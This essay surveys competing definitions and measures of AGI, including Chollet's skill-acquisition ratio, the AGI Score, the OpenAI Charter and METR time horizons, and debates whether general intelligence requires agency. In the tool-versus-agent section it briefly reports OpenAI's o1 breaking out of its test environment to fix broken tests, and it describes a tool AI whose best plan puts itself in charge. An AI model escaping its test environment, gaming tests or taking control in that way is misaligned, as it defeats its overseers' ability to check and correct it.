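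*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two objections that would remain even if K were computable. First, the score depends on the choice of reference machine. A machine with chess built in, for example, would make chess a simple environment. Second, performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, about the information in 13 typed characters, determines nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex. An agent could therefore score close to the maximum and still fail at everything people hope AGI will do.

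### Efficiency at acquiring skill

A system can also perform well because its makers gave it an enormous amount of practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore separates skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system does at a task. Intelligence is how efficiently it turns its priors (what it started with) and its experience (what it has practised) into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems start with the same priors and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled at such tasks is more intelligent.

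The formal version has a training phase and a test phase. During training, the system repeatedly writes a program for the task, runs it in a new situation, and revises its own state based on the score and any other feedback. The test phase runs the last program, unchanged, in new situations. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system in this sense, while the finished network for one game is only a program with a skill. Kenton and colleagues drew nearly the same distinction, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy.

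Some tests demand little more than repetition of the training, so Chollet measures how much a task demands beyond it. He calls this generalization difficulty:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

H is the length of a shortest program, which Legg and Hutter call K. Sol is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and TrainSol is the shortest that does as well as possible in training. H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol when given TrainSol. If Sol for a video game takes 1,000 bits, and producing it from TrainSol takes 300 bits, the generalization difficulty is 300/1,000, or 0.3. If TrainSol is already good enough for the test levels, the difficulty is 0.

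Chollet does not expect the simplest solution to the training levels to generalize best, because a program compressed to fit the past discards whatever the past didn't require, and some of that may be useful later.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the measure as how fast a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. Legg and Hutter asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. A ratio of this kind favours the child, who can do less but learns quickly from little experience. It counts against a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Two models with identical test scores would get different ratings if one needed a thousandth of the data the other did.

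The ratio explains why people hesitate to call a system intelligent when it has memorised the answers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this kind of efficiency is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. An employer, for example, has reason to prefer an experienced accountant to a quick learner with no training. The measure is also hard to apply. H is not computable either, and nobody knows how to express a large language model's relevant training experience in bits. Benchmarks that Chollet's work inspired, such as ARC-AGI-3, only approximate the idea by giving systems unfamiliar puzzles and little practice.

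### Breadth and level of performance

The Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023), grades systems by what they can do, regardless of how they acquired their abilities, and rates performance separately from breadth. Above the entry level, "Emerging", a system is Competent if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. Each grade has a narrow and a general version. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso. The general version covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", as quoted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

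The grid lets people agree about where a system stands even if they disagree about whether AGI has arrived. But its readers have reported its ratings differently. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it rated the systems of about 2024 as Emerging AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives the grid's rating as Competent narrow AI, with no level of real AGI. A model could be competent at some tasks and only emerging across the full range, so the two accounts may differ partly over whether "Emerging AGI" is a kind of AGI or a stage before it.

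Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework makes generality all-or-nothing, so they proposed five grades of it. The standard for the general column is also vaguer than the percentiles suggest, because Competent AGI means reaching the 50th percentile on "most" tasks. A percentile is exact only after someone has listed the tasks and tested skilled people on them.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes such a list, dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An evaluator would give a system tasks for each faculty, ideally private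 ones that could not have been in its training data and that a third party has checked. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system outperformed on each faculty.

This sample sets a different bar from "skilled adults". Beating half of all adults with a secondary education at legal questions is much easier than beating half of all lawyers. But having to do well in every faculty makes the test harder. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, and that a system above the median in all ten is likely to perform well in many real situations. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are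 positively correlated, but even if the scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in 11 would be. A system could therefore fail this test and still have a better profile than most of the people in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues present the ten faculties as a hypothesis about what a general system needs. They invented the profiles they print to show the method. In March 2026 they found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how a weakness in one faculty affects real-world work.

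### Tests designed for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and publishes scores against that standard. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and organises them by the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how scores on many tests rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

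| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI Score | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's profile is very jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new information, such as a story it has heard or a preference that a user mentioned last week. Because the definition is so specific, critics can see exactly where a system falls short and dispute individual scores. However, the definition leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict how much work a system could automate.

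GPT-5's AGI Score of 57% depends on how its ten ability scores are averaged. The AGI Score is a plain average, so a strong ability can offset a weak one. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. For GPT-5 the product is 9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 0, which gives a geometric mean of 0%. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 10 for memory storage instead of 0, its plain average would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 49%.

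Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a plain average overstates generality, and uses a family of averages that contains both of these:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p sets how far strengths may compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati computes the average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean height of the resulting curve. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

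Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, not 0%, because the calculation replaces each zero with 0.000001 so that the formula still works. The result depends on that replacement value and on the units. It is about 10% when the published scores are entered as percentages and about 15% when they are entered as fractions of 1. None of these figures measures an ability of GPT-5. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 57% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because scores on a puzzle test depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles.

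The better argument for a strict average is that abilities depend on one another. A system that forgets everything overnight will struggle with a month-long project, however good it is at mathematics. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* reports that Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, comparing intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. But a strict average gives absurd results for some people. A profoundly deaf historian might score 0 for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean 0% even though she clearly has general intelligence. The right average depends on whether a task needs all ten abilities at once or only some of them.

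Each of these averages reaches 100% only if every ability does, so the choice between them doesn't affect which systems meet a 100% threshold. It does affect claims about how far away AGI is, and which systems qualify if the threshold is lower. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, made a forecast for a score of 95% or more, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. Under the plain average, a system with full marks for nine abilities and only 5 out of 10 for memory storage would score 95%.

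Many stronger models have come out since GPT-5, and some of the gaps in the table have probably closed. But the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so 57% should not be read as the score of current systems.

An employer can learn a lot about a person from a short test because people who do well on it tend to do well at many other things. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that psychologists base their definition of general intelligence on this kind of statistical pattern, and that the debate about AGI has largely ignored their work. If abilities don't correlate in the same way in language models, we would learn less from a model's full marks on the ten abilities than from a person's.

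### Economically valuable work

The standard in OpenAI's Charter is based on work. To count as AGI, systems must be highly autonomous and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. This is the only definition here that makes autonomy a separate requirement. The definition doesn't mention the mind, and its strength is that it needs no theory of intelligence. Employers already judge whether work is good enough, and they lose money if they are wrong, so a system can't meet the standard just by doing well on an artificial test.

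However, the wording omits most of the details needed to apply it. "Most" could refer to hours worked, wages paid or the number of occupations. Unlike "Levels of AGI" and the AGI Score, the Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so whether a system needs a robot body depends on how "most" is measured. The Charter also doesn't specify which year's work to count. Machines now outperform people at most of the work that people did in 1800, much of it on farms, but people now do other work. If "economically valuable work" always means whatever people are still paid for, tasks stop counting once machines take them over.

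The Charter's standard is also much higher than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their tests are designed so that a well-educated adult scores 100%. But no single adult outperforms other people at most economically valuable work. A good surgeon, for example, is usually no better at plumbing than an average plumber. A system could therefore have an AGI Score of 100% and still fall well short of the Charter's standard.

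The available evidence on GPT-6 Astra covers only samples of office work. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. The Charter would require a comparison with people doing the same job, which neither score provides.

### Declining to define it

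Some people conclude that searching for a definition is a mistake. According to Hindustan Times, Sam Altman called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best. AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that a bad operational definition is worse than none. For example, someone who defines happiness as the number of times a person smiles each day understands happiness less well than before.

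A related argument is that every definition contains a judgment about which abilities matter, and that such judgments are about values, not facts. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* observes that ideas of intelligence vary across places and times. The definitions above support the argument. The AGI Score includes English punctuation and the history of the United States, so a well-educated adult in Osaka might lose marks. Burnell and colleagues leave touch and smell out of their detailed list, though a carpenter or a cook might include them. Chollet's mathematical definition assigns a value to each task, and he calls these values its "subjective frame of reference."

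This argument shows that no definition is neutral, but not that definitions are useless. People already measure other things that depend on value judgments. A price index, for example, depends on which goods statisticians include, and it may be a poor guide to costs for someone who rarely buys fuel. But the statisticians publish the list of goods, so anyone can check the index or calculate a different one. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can show that a claim to have built it is false, which helps companies that use such claims to sell their products.

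### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", an essay in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal, and Marcus published a longer version. According to the reply, the essay relies on benchmark results and treats success in Turing's test as evidence of AGI.

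The reply makes three main objections to the essay. First, benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material, so a model that scores high may do worse in slightly different situations. Second, Turing's test is easy to game, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman did by exploiting its judges' gullibility. Third, the essay changes what AGI has historically meant, which is robust and flexible competence in new situations.

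They add that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Few people would say this shows that pigeons have general intelligence. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same ratings. But when the evidence was limited or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models often answered confidently.

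This last argument fits poorly with the reply's own source for the original meaning of general intelligence, Legg and Hutter, whose definition depends only on how an agent behaves, not on how it works inside. The news experiment doesn't require looking inside the models either, because they behaved differently from people when the evidence was poor, and a broader test would have recorded the difference. The reply's strongest point is therefore that a few dozen benchmarks are a small and unrepresentative sample of the situations a general system would have to handle, so good results on them are limited evidence about the rest.

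Whether the essay changed the subject depends on which earlier definition of AGI is the standard. If AGI means matching a typical adult across many familiar tasks, the essay has a reasonable case. If it means learning new skills efficiently, or having no severe weakness, success in conversation is far from sufficient evidence. Some of the reply's evidence, such as its claim that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, also became weaker when Astra appeared seven months later.

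### One system, several verdicts

Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with a wide range of tests that researchers have proposed. The Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. It separated Astra's results from those of earlier models, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. For Turing's test, for example, it found results only for earlier GPT models. It also did not credit Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped verify it.

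Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed on a threshold for generality. They chose ten very different tasks, from following the plot of an unseen film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books, and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these tasks when he rejected Huang's claim. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also argued that Astra doesn't meet conventional definitions of AGI, because its progress in areas such as programming doesn't show general ability.

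Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, saying that he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* but now argues from ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The criticism is partly right. Most well-educated adults could not write a Pulitzer-calibre book, yet by definition they have an AGI Score of 100%. However, Marcus and Brundage offered their threshold as strong evidence of generality, not as a definition of it. Such a test can be harder than generality requires, just as winning a marathon is strong evidence of fitness even though most fit people couldn't do it. Failing the test therefore shows very little, so Marcus can't use Astra's failures on the hardest tasks to show that it isn't AGI.

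The table sets out what each definition asks for and what the published evidence on Astra provides.

| Definition | What it asks for | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Reward across all computable environments | None possible directly, because K is not computable |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Skill gained relative to priors and experience | Quick learning of unfamiliar games, but no measure of the training behind it |
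| "Levels of AGI" | A percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Scores on selected benchmarks, not on a representative list |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | A percentile of educated adults in each faculty | Incomplete, since good tests were lacking for several faculties in March 2026 |
| AGI Score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks for ten abilities | No score on the project page in August 2026, before the launch |
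| OpenAI's Charter | Autonomous superiority at most economically valuable work | 59.3% and 41.4% on two samples of office work |

Most of the cells record missing evidence, not evidence that Astra failed. The verdicts differ even where the facts are not in dispute. Forrester calls Astra an early, competent form of AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, but concedes that Astra's learning is confined to a single session and its collaboration is unreliable. *A Definition of AGI* gives no marks for long-term memory storage to learning that disappears with the session, and a system without those marks can't reach 100%.

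## Whether general intelligence requires agency

OpenAI's Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, while most other definitions don't. If a system could be generally intelligent while only answering questions, the Charter's extra requirement is just a choice about which systems to call AGI. If no such system is possible, the other definitions implicitly require agency too. Systems can be sorted into four kinds by whether they have general intelligence and whether they have agency.

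| | Only answers | Selects actions toward a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | A Waymo car, which drives |
| General | ChatGPT-3.5 used only for conversation, at a low level of ability; an oracle that can answer anything, in imagination | A human adult; GPT-6 Astra in a harness, if it is general enough |

Some narrow AI systems are agents and others are not. AlphaFold outperforms the best scientists at predicting protein structures, its only task, but Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, don't count it as an agent because it takes no action beyond making the prediction. A Waymo car acts all day but can only drive, which shows that agency doesn't require general intelligence.

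The dispute is about whether a system can have general intelligence without agency. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) rated ChatGPT and similar models as "Emerging AGI", meaning that they did about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, at most tasks. Even if these models show that a weak general system needs no agency, a strong one might still need it.

### What the definitions assume

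Legg and Hutter build agency into their definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, an agent is any function that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and returns the next action. An action is a symbol from a fixed set, so a written answer counts as one, and a system that only answers questions is an agent in their sense. They allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having an objective, but add that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. A system that only answers questions seems to be a counterexample, because anyone could observe its intelligence by asking it a question. Legg and Hutter could reply that its objective is to answer correctly, but that would make agency a very weak requirement.

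The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" is more demanding, since it excludes a system that waits for questions.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, on a scale from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, "AI as an Agent". The levels between are tool, consultant, collaborator and expert. They expect that greater ability will make higher levels of autonomy workable, but people would still choose the level and might use an AGI only as a consultant. They do require a general system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. Neither requirement rules out a system that only responds to queries, since it can ask for help by replying with a question.

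Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether general intelligence requires agency. In their human test battery, an examiner sets every task, so the system never has to decide what to do next or whether to act. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts measurable definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement. None of these families has to include agency, although the Charter's economic definition does.

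### The argument that hard problems require action

The debate began with a proposal about safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. A tool in this sense calculates which action would best achieve some aim and reports the result, while an agent carries out the action it calculates. Karnofsky thought people should expect AGI to work as a tool by default.

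The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would be less intelligent than agents as well as less useful. One premise is that hard problems require information that a system can get only by acting. Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000°C, at which a new material breaks down. If she relies on tests that other people ran at random temperatures, she needs about 2,000 of them to narrow the gap between the hottest sample that survived and the coolest that failed to one degree on average. If she chooses the temperatures herself, she can start at 500°C, go on to 250°C or 750°C depending on the result, and halve the gap each time. Ten tests are enough, because 1,000/2¹⁰ is just under 1. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which letting the learner pick the examples reduces the number needed for an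 error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

The premise is true, but it only requires that somebody run the tests. A system with no control over the furnace could answer the chemist's questions by telling her to try 750°C next, leaving her to act on the answer. This is slower than letting the system control the furnace, and for some problems far too slow, but the delay doesn't limit which problems the system can reason about.

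Gwern also argues that choosing what to compute is a kind of action. Modern neural networks use attention, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Some also control how long they run on a problem, and training algorithms can select which examples to learn from and set how large a correction to make after each one. Each of these choices can improve the result. Gwern sees them as the same kind of thing as moving a robot arm, because an algorithm has no sharp boundary with its environment.

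Counting attention as action makes agency too easy to achieve. A routine for calculating the area under a curve may take more samples where the curve bends sharply. It chooses what to compute, but calling it an agent would be as uninformative as calling a thermostat one. By the same standard, every current language model is an agent, and general intelligence requires agency only in a sense too broad to distinguish Google Maps from a self-driving car. A model that abandons one approach to a proof and tries another comes closer to planning, but its choices still affect only its own work.

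Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which matches what the tool does, and it can do better whenever other actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act. That assumption may fail when training is limited, and Gwern concedes that training agents can take much more computation. Even if the proof holds, it doesn't show that general intelligence requires agency.

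The remaining premise is that competition favours systems that act. If a person takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. People may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the human partner's mistakes.

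This is a good explanation of why companies build agents, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires agency. Every AGI could turn out to be an agent only because customers preferred agents. The prediction is also open to dispute, since Drexler (2019) proposes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that collections of specialised services could provide general ability instead.

Other writers argue that a tool would not stay a tool. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The AI itself is the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may put the AI in charge of carrying it out. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which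 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. If this is right, it may be hard to keep a system in the bottom left cell. But these arguments start with a system in that cell, so they assume that general intelligence without agency is at least possible.

### What a planner has to contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky objected that no program can check every action. Even for Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple and exact, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He argued that a planner that surpassed people at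 such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

Reporting the plan is also difficult. If a user asks Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. To be understood, a program must choose among explanations, and the obvious rule is to pick the one that leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs. But a program that follows this rule selects its output for its effect on a person, which is very close to selecting an action to achieve a goal.

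Yudkowsky argued that a planning oracle would be hard to make safe, but he didn't claim that it was impossible. One of his points counts against the need for agency. He says a planner and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside, because both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and a grasp of what the user wants. If so, these shared parts supply most of the intelligence, and carrying out the plan adds little.

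### The argument that answering is enough

The most detailed design for a system that stays in the bottom left cell is Scientist AI, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Its developers would train it to explain observations, using an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers.

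Bengio and colleagues claim that such a system could design experiments without being an agent. In the standard approach, it would calculate how much uncertainty each experiment is likely to remove. Suppose two theories are equally probable, which is one bit of uncertainty. Experiment A gives a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. Experiment B does so 60% and 40% of the time. After A, the scientist will be 90% sure of one theory or the other, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. After B, she will be only 60% sure, which leaves 0.97 bits. The system can work out from these probabilities alone that A is the better experiment. This supports the reply to Gwern's first premise, because the system identifies the most informative action and a person performs it.

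Answers can still affect the world. A forecast that a candidate will win an election might help her win, and a system that favoured such forecasts would be steering events. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for the probability of her winning in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. The published forecast may still sway voters, but the system wouldn't have chosen it for that reason. Their system reports whatever its theories imply, unlike Yudkowsky's planner, which picks the explanation that will have the best effect on the user.

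Scientist AI is a research plan, so nobody can yet compare its abilities with those of an agent. Its designers concede that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". A finished Scientist AI could not run a company, for example, though it could in principle do very well on questions about running one. Whether it would count as AGI therefore depends on whether the definition includes such tasks.

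Others hold that systems in the bottom left cell have existed for years. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics in several languages, handle many kinds of task and learn new ones from a few examples in the prompt. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, one that opens up many others. Human reasoning does not depend on language in this way, since some patients who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

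The main objections to this claim have little to do with agency. Morris and colleagues say that a model must also perform reliably at the tasks it covers. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole internet first. These are good reasons to doubt that the label fit the models of 2023, but they would apply equally to an agent that made the same mistakes or needed as much data.

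The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, because AI systems complete tasks without understanding anything. In his earlier work with Jeff Sanders, an agent had to interact with its environment, change its state without direct outside prompting, and adapt its own rules. None of these conditions involves understanding, so a machine can meet them all and still lack intelligence in Floridi's sense. Legg and Hutter would describe the same machines differently, because they define intelligence as success across many environments. Floridi's account also can't show that a system could be intelligent without agency, because it covers only the reverse case.

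Chai and Railton reach nearly the opposite conclusion and call agency a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent. But they describe agency as seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this independently. General intelligence surely requires some of these, such as representation and learning, but it doesn't follow that it requires goals or independence. They also argue that intelligence in animals evolved together with agency. This is plausible, but animals had to act to get food, and that pressure doesn't apply to computer programs.

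### An oracle, and an oracle in a loop

A hypothetical oracle that answered every question correctly but did nothing else would get top marks on the "Levels of AGI" grid for every task that can be put as a question. It would fail the Charter's definition, because someone else would have to do the work. It would also score low on Legg and Hutter's formula. In their framework, the environment sends an observation, such as "wall ahead", and accepts one of a few permitted moves in reply. An observation isn't a question, so the oracle would do nothing useful and collect little reward. But a programmer could add a line of code that follows each observation with "Which move will bring the most reward?" and passes on the answer. The oracle would then choose the best move every time and score as high as any agent could, though it is hard to believe that one line of code contains that much intelligence.

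An oracle that is always right is also impossible, because it would have to know things it has no way of finding out. A realistic version reasons perfectly from the evidence it has. If someone asks which of two sealed boxes contains a coin, it answers that the chances are equal, and it can recommend opening one. An agent could open a box itself. The realistic oracle therefore knows less than an agent could, but that doesn't make it less intelligent, just as a detective doesn't become more intelligent by visiting the scene of the crime.

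A programmer could put the realistic oracle in a simple loop, like the harness around a language model. At each turn, the software queries the oracle for the available action most likely to achieve the goal, carries out that action and includes the result in the next query.

The loop adds agency by almost any criterion. For example, the oracle and the loop together pass the causal test because they would stop using a refund tool that began to charge customers. Autonomy and efficacy would rise on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, while generality would stay the same.

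The programmer can test whether the loop also adds intelligence by replacing each part in turn. The loop achieves almost nothing if a coin toss replaces the oracle. But an obedient assistant who carries out each recommendation and reports back can replace the loop and get equally good results, only more slowly. The intelligence therefore seems to be in the oracle, while the loop supplies the ability to act and access to new information. Someone who defines intelligence as success at achieving goals can still say that the loop adds intelligence, but would have to say the same of the assistant.

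Real language models make mistakes, unlike a perfect oracle, so the loop reveals more about them. A model that gives the right answer 99% of the time does very well on single questions, but if a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the model will succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To do better, it has to notice and recover from its mistakes and keep track of what it has already tried. The loop doesn't give a model these abilities, but it does show whether the model has them, which a test of single answers may not.

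### Evidence, ingredient or cause

Progress on agents could therefore at least be evidence of progress toward AGI, even if general intelligence doesn't require agency. When an agent completes a long and varied task, one explanation is that the model inside it has broad ability. That explanation would be less plausible if agents kept getting better at the tasks companies train them on while the same models made no progress on unfamiliar problems. The gains would then probably come from practice on those tasks or from better software around the model. If models instead got better at answering hard questions while agents didn't improve, agent scores would underestimate the models' general ability.

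Agency could also be necessary for AGI. The Charter makes it necessary by definition, and Gwern's first premise, in its strongest form, would make it necessary in practice. Agents that improved without becoming more general would not refute either claim, because agency could be necessary without being sufficient. A highly capable general system that only answered questions would refute the practical claim, but not the Charter's definition, under which it would not count as AGI.

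Finally, agents could cause AGI by doing the research that leads to it. They would not have to be general themselves, and the system they helped to build would not have to be an agent. A narrow programming agent might write much of the code for a Scientist AI. This claim would be weakened if agents did more and more of the research but the models it produced improved no faster than before. It would not be weakened by evidence that agents can do a lot without being general.

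## What longer tasks and benchmark scores show about general ability

People who treat progress on agents as evidence of progress toward AGI usually rely on a short argument.

- Agents are completing longer and longer tasks.
- Long tasks require planning, correcting mistakes and knowing about many different things.
- Therefore, rising task length tracks general ability.

Most of the evidence that agents can complete longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That claim goes well beyond the chart, which measures the difficulty of the software tasks that agents can complete.

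### How METR measures task length

METR calls its measure the time horizon and expresses it in hours of human work. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. Collect the tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has a clear criterion for success that a program can check.
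2. Time skilled people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, because √(1 × 4) = 2.
3. Run the model. METR puts it in a harness and makes six attempts at each task (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the original study). Reviewers then check suspicious attempts for cheating.
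4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time t: P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k). The number h sets where the curve falls, and k sets how steeply.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This happens at t = h, since (h/h)^k = 1 and P = 1/2. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 0.83, values that roughly match METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The curve then puts the agent's chance of success at 91% for a one-hour task, 80% for a three-hour task, 50% for a 16-hour task and 24% for a 64-hour task.

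These chances are averages over tasks of the same length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, for example. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is therefore a good guide to how hard it is for a model, but some other property of the tasks matters too.

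### The trend and its margins of error

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The table combines some of those estimates with two later ones. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the Mythos Preview figure is a lower bound.

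| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
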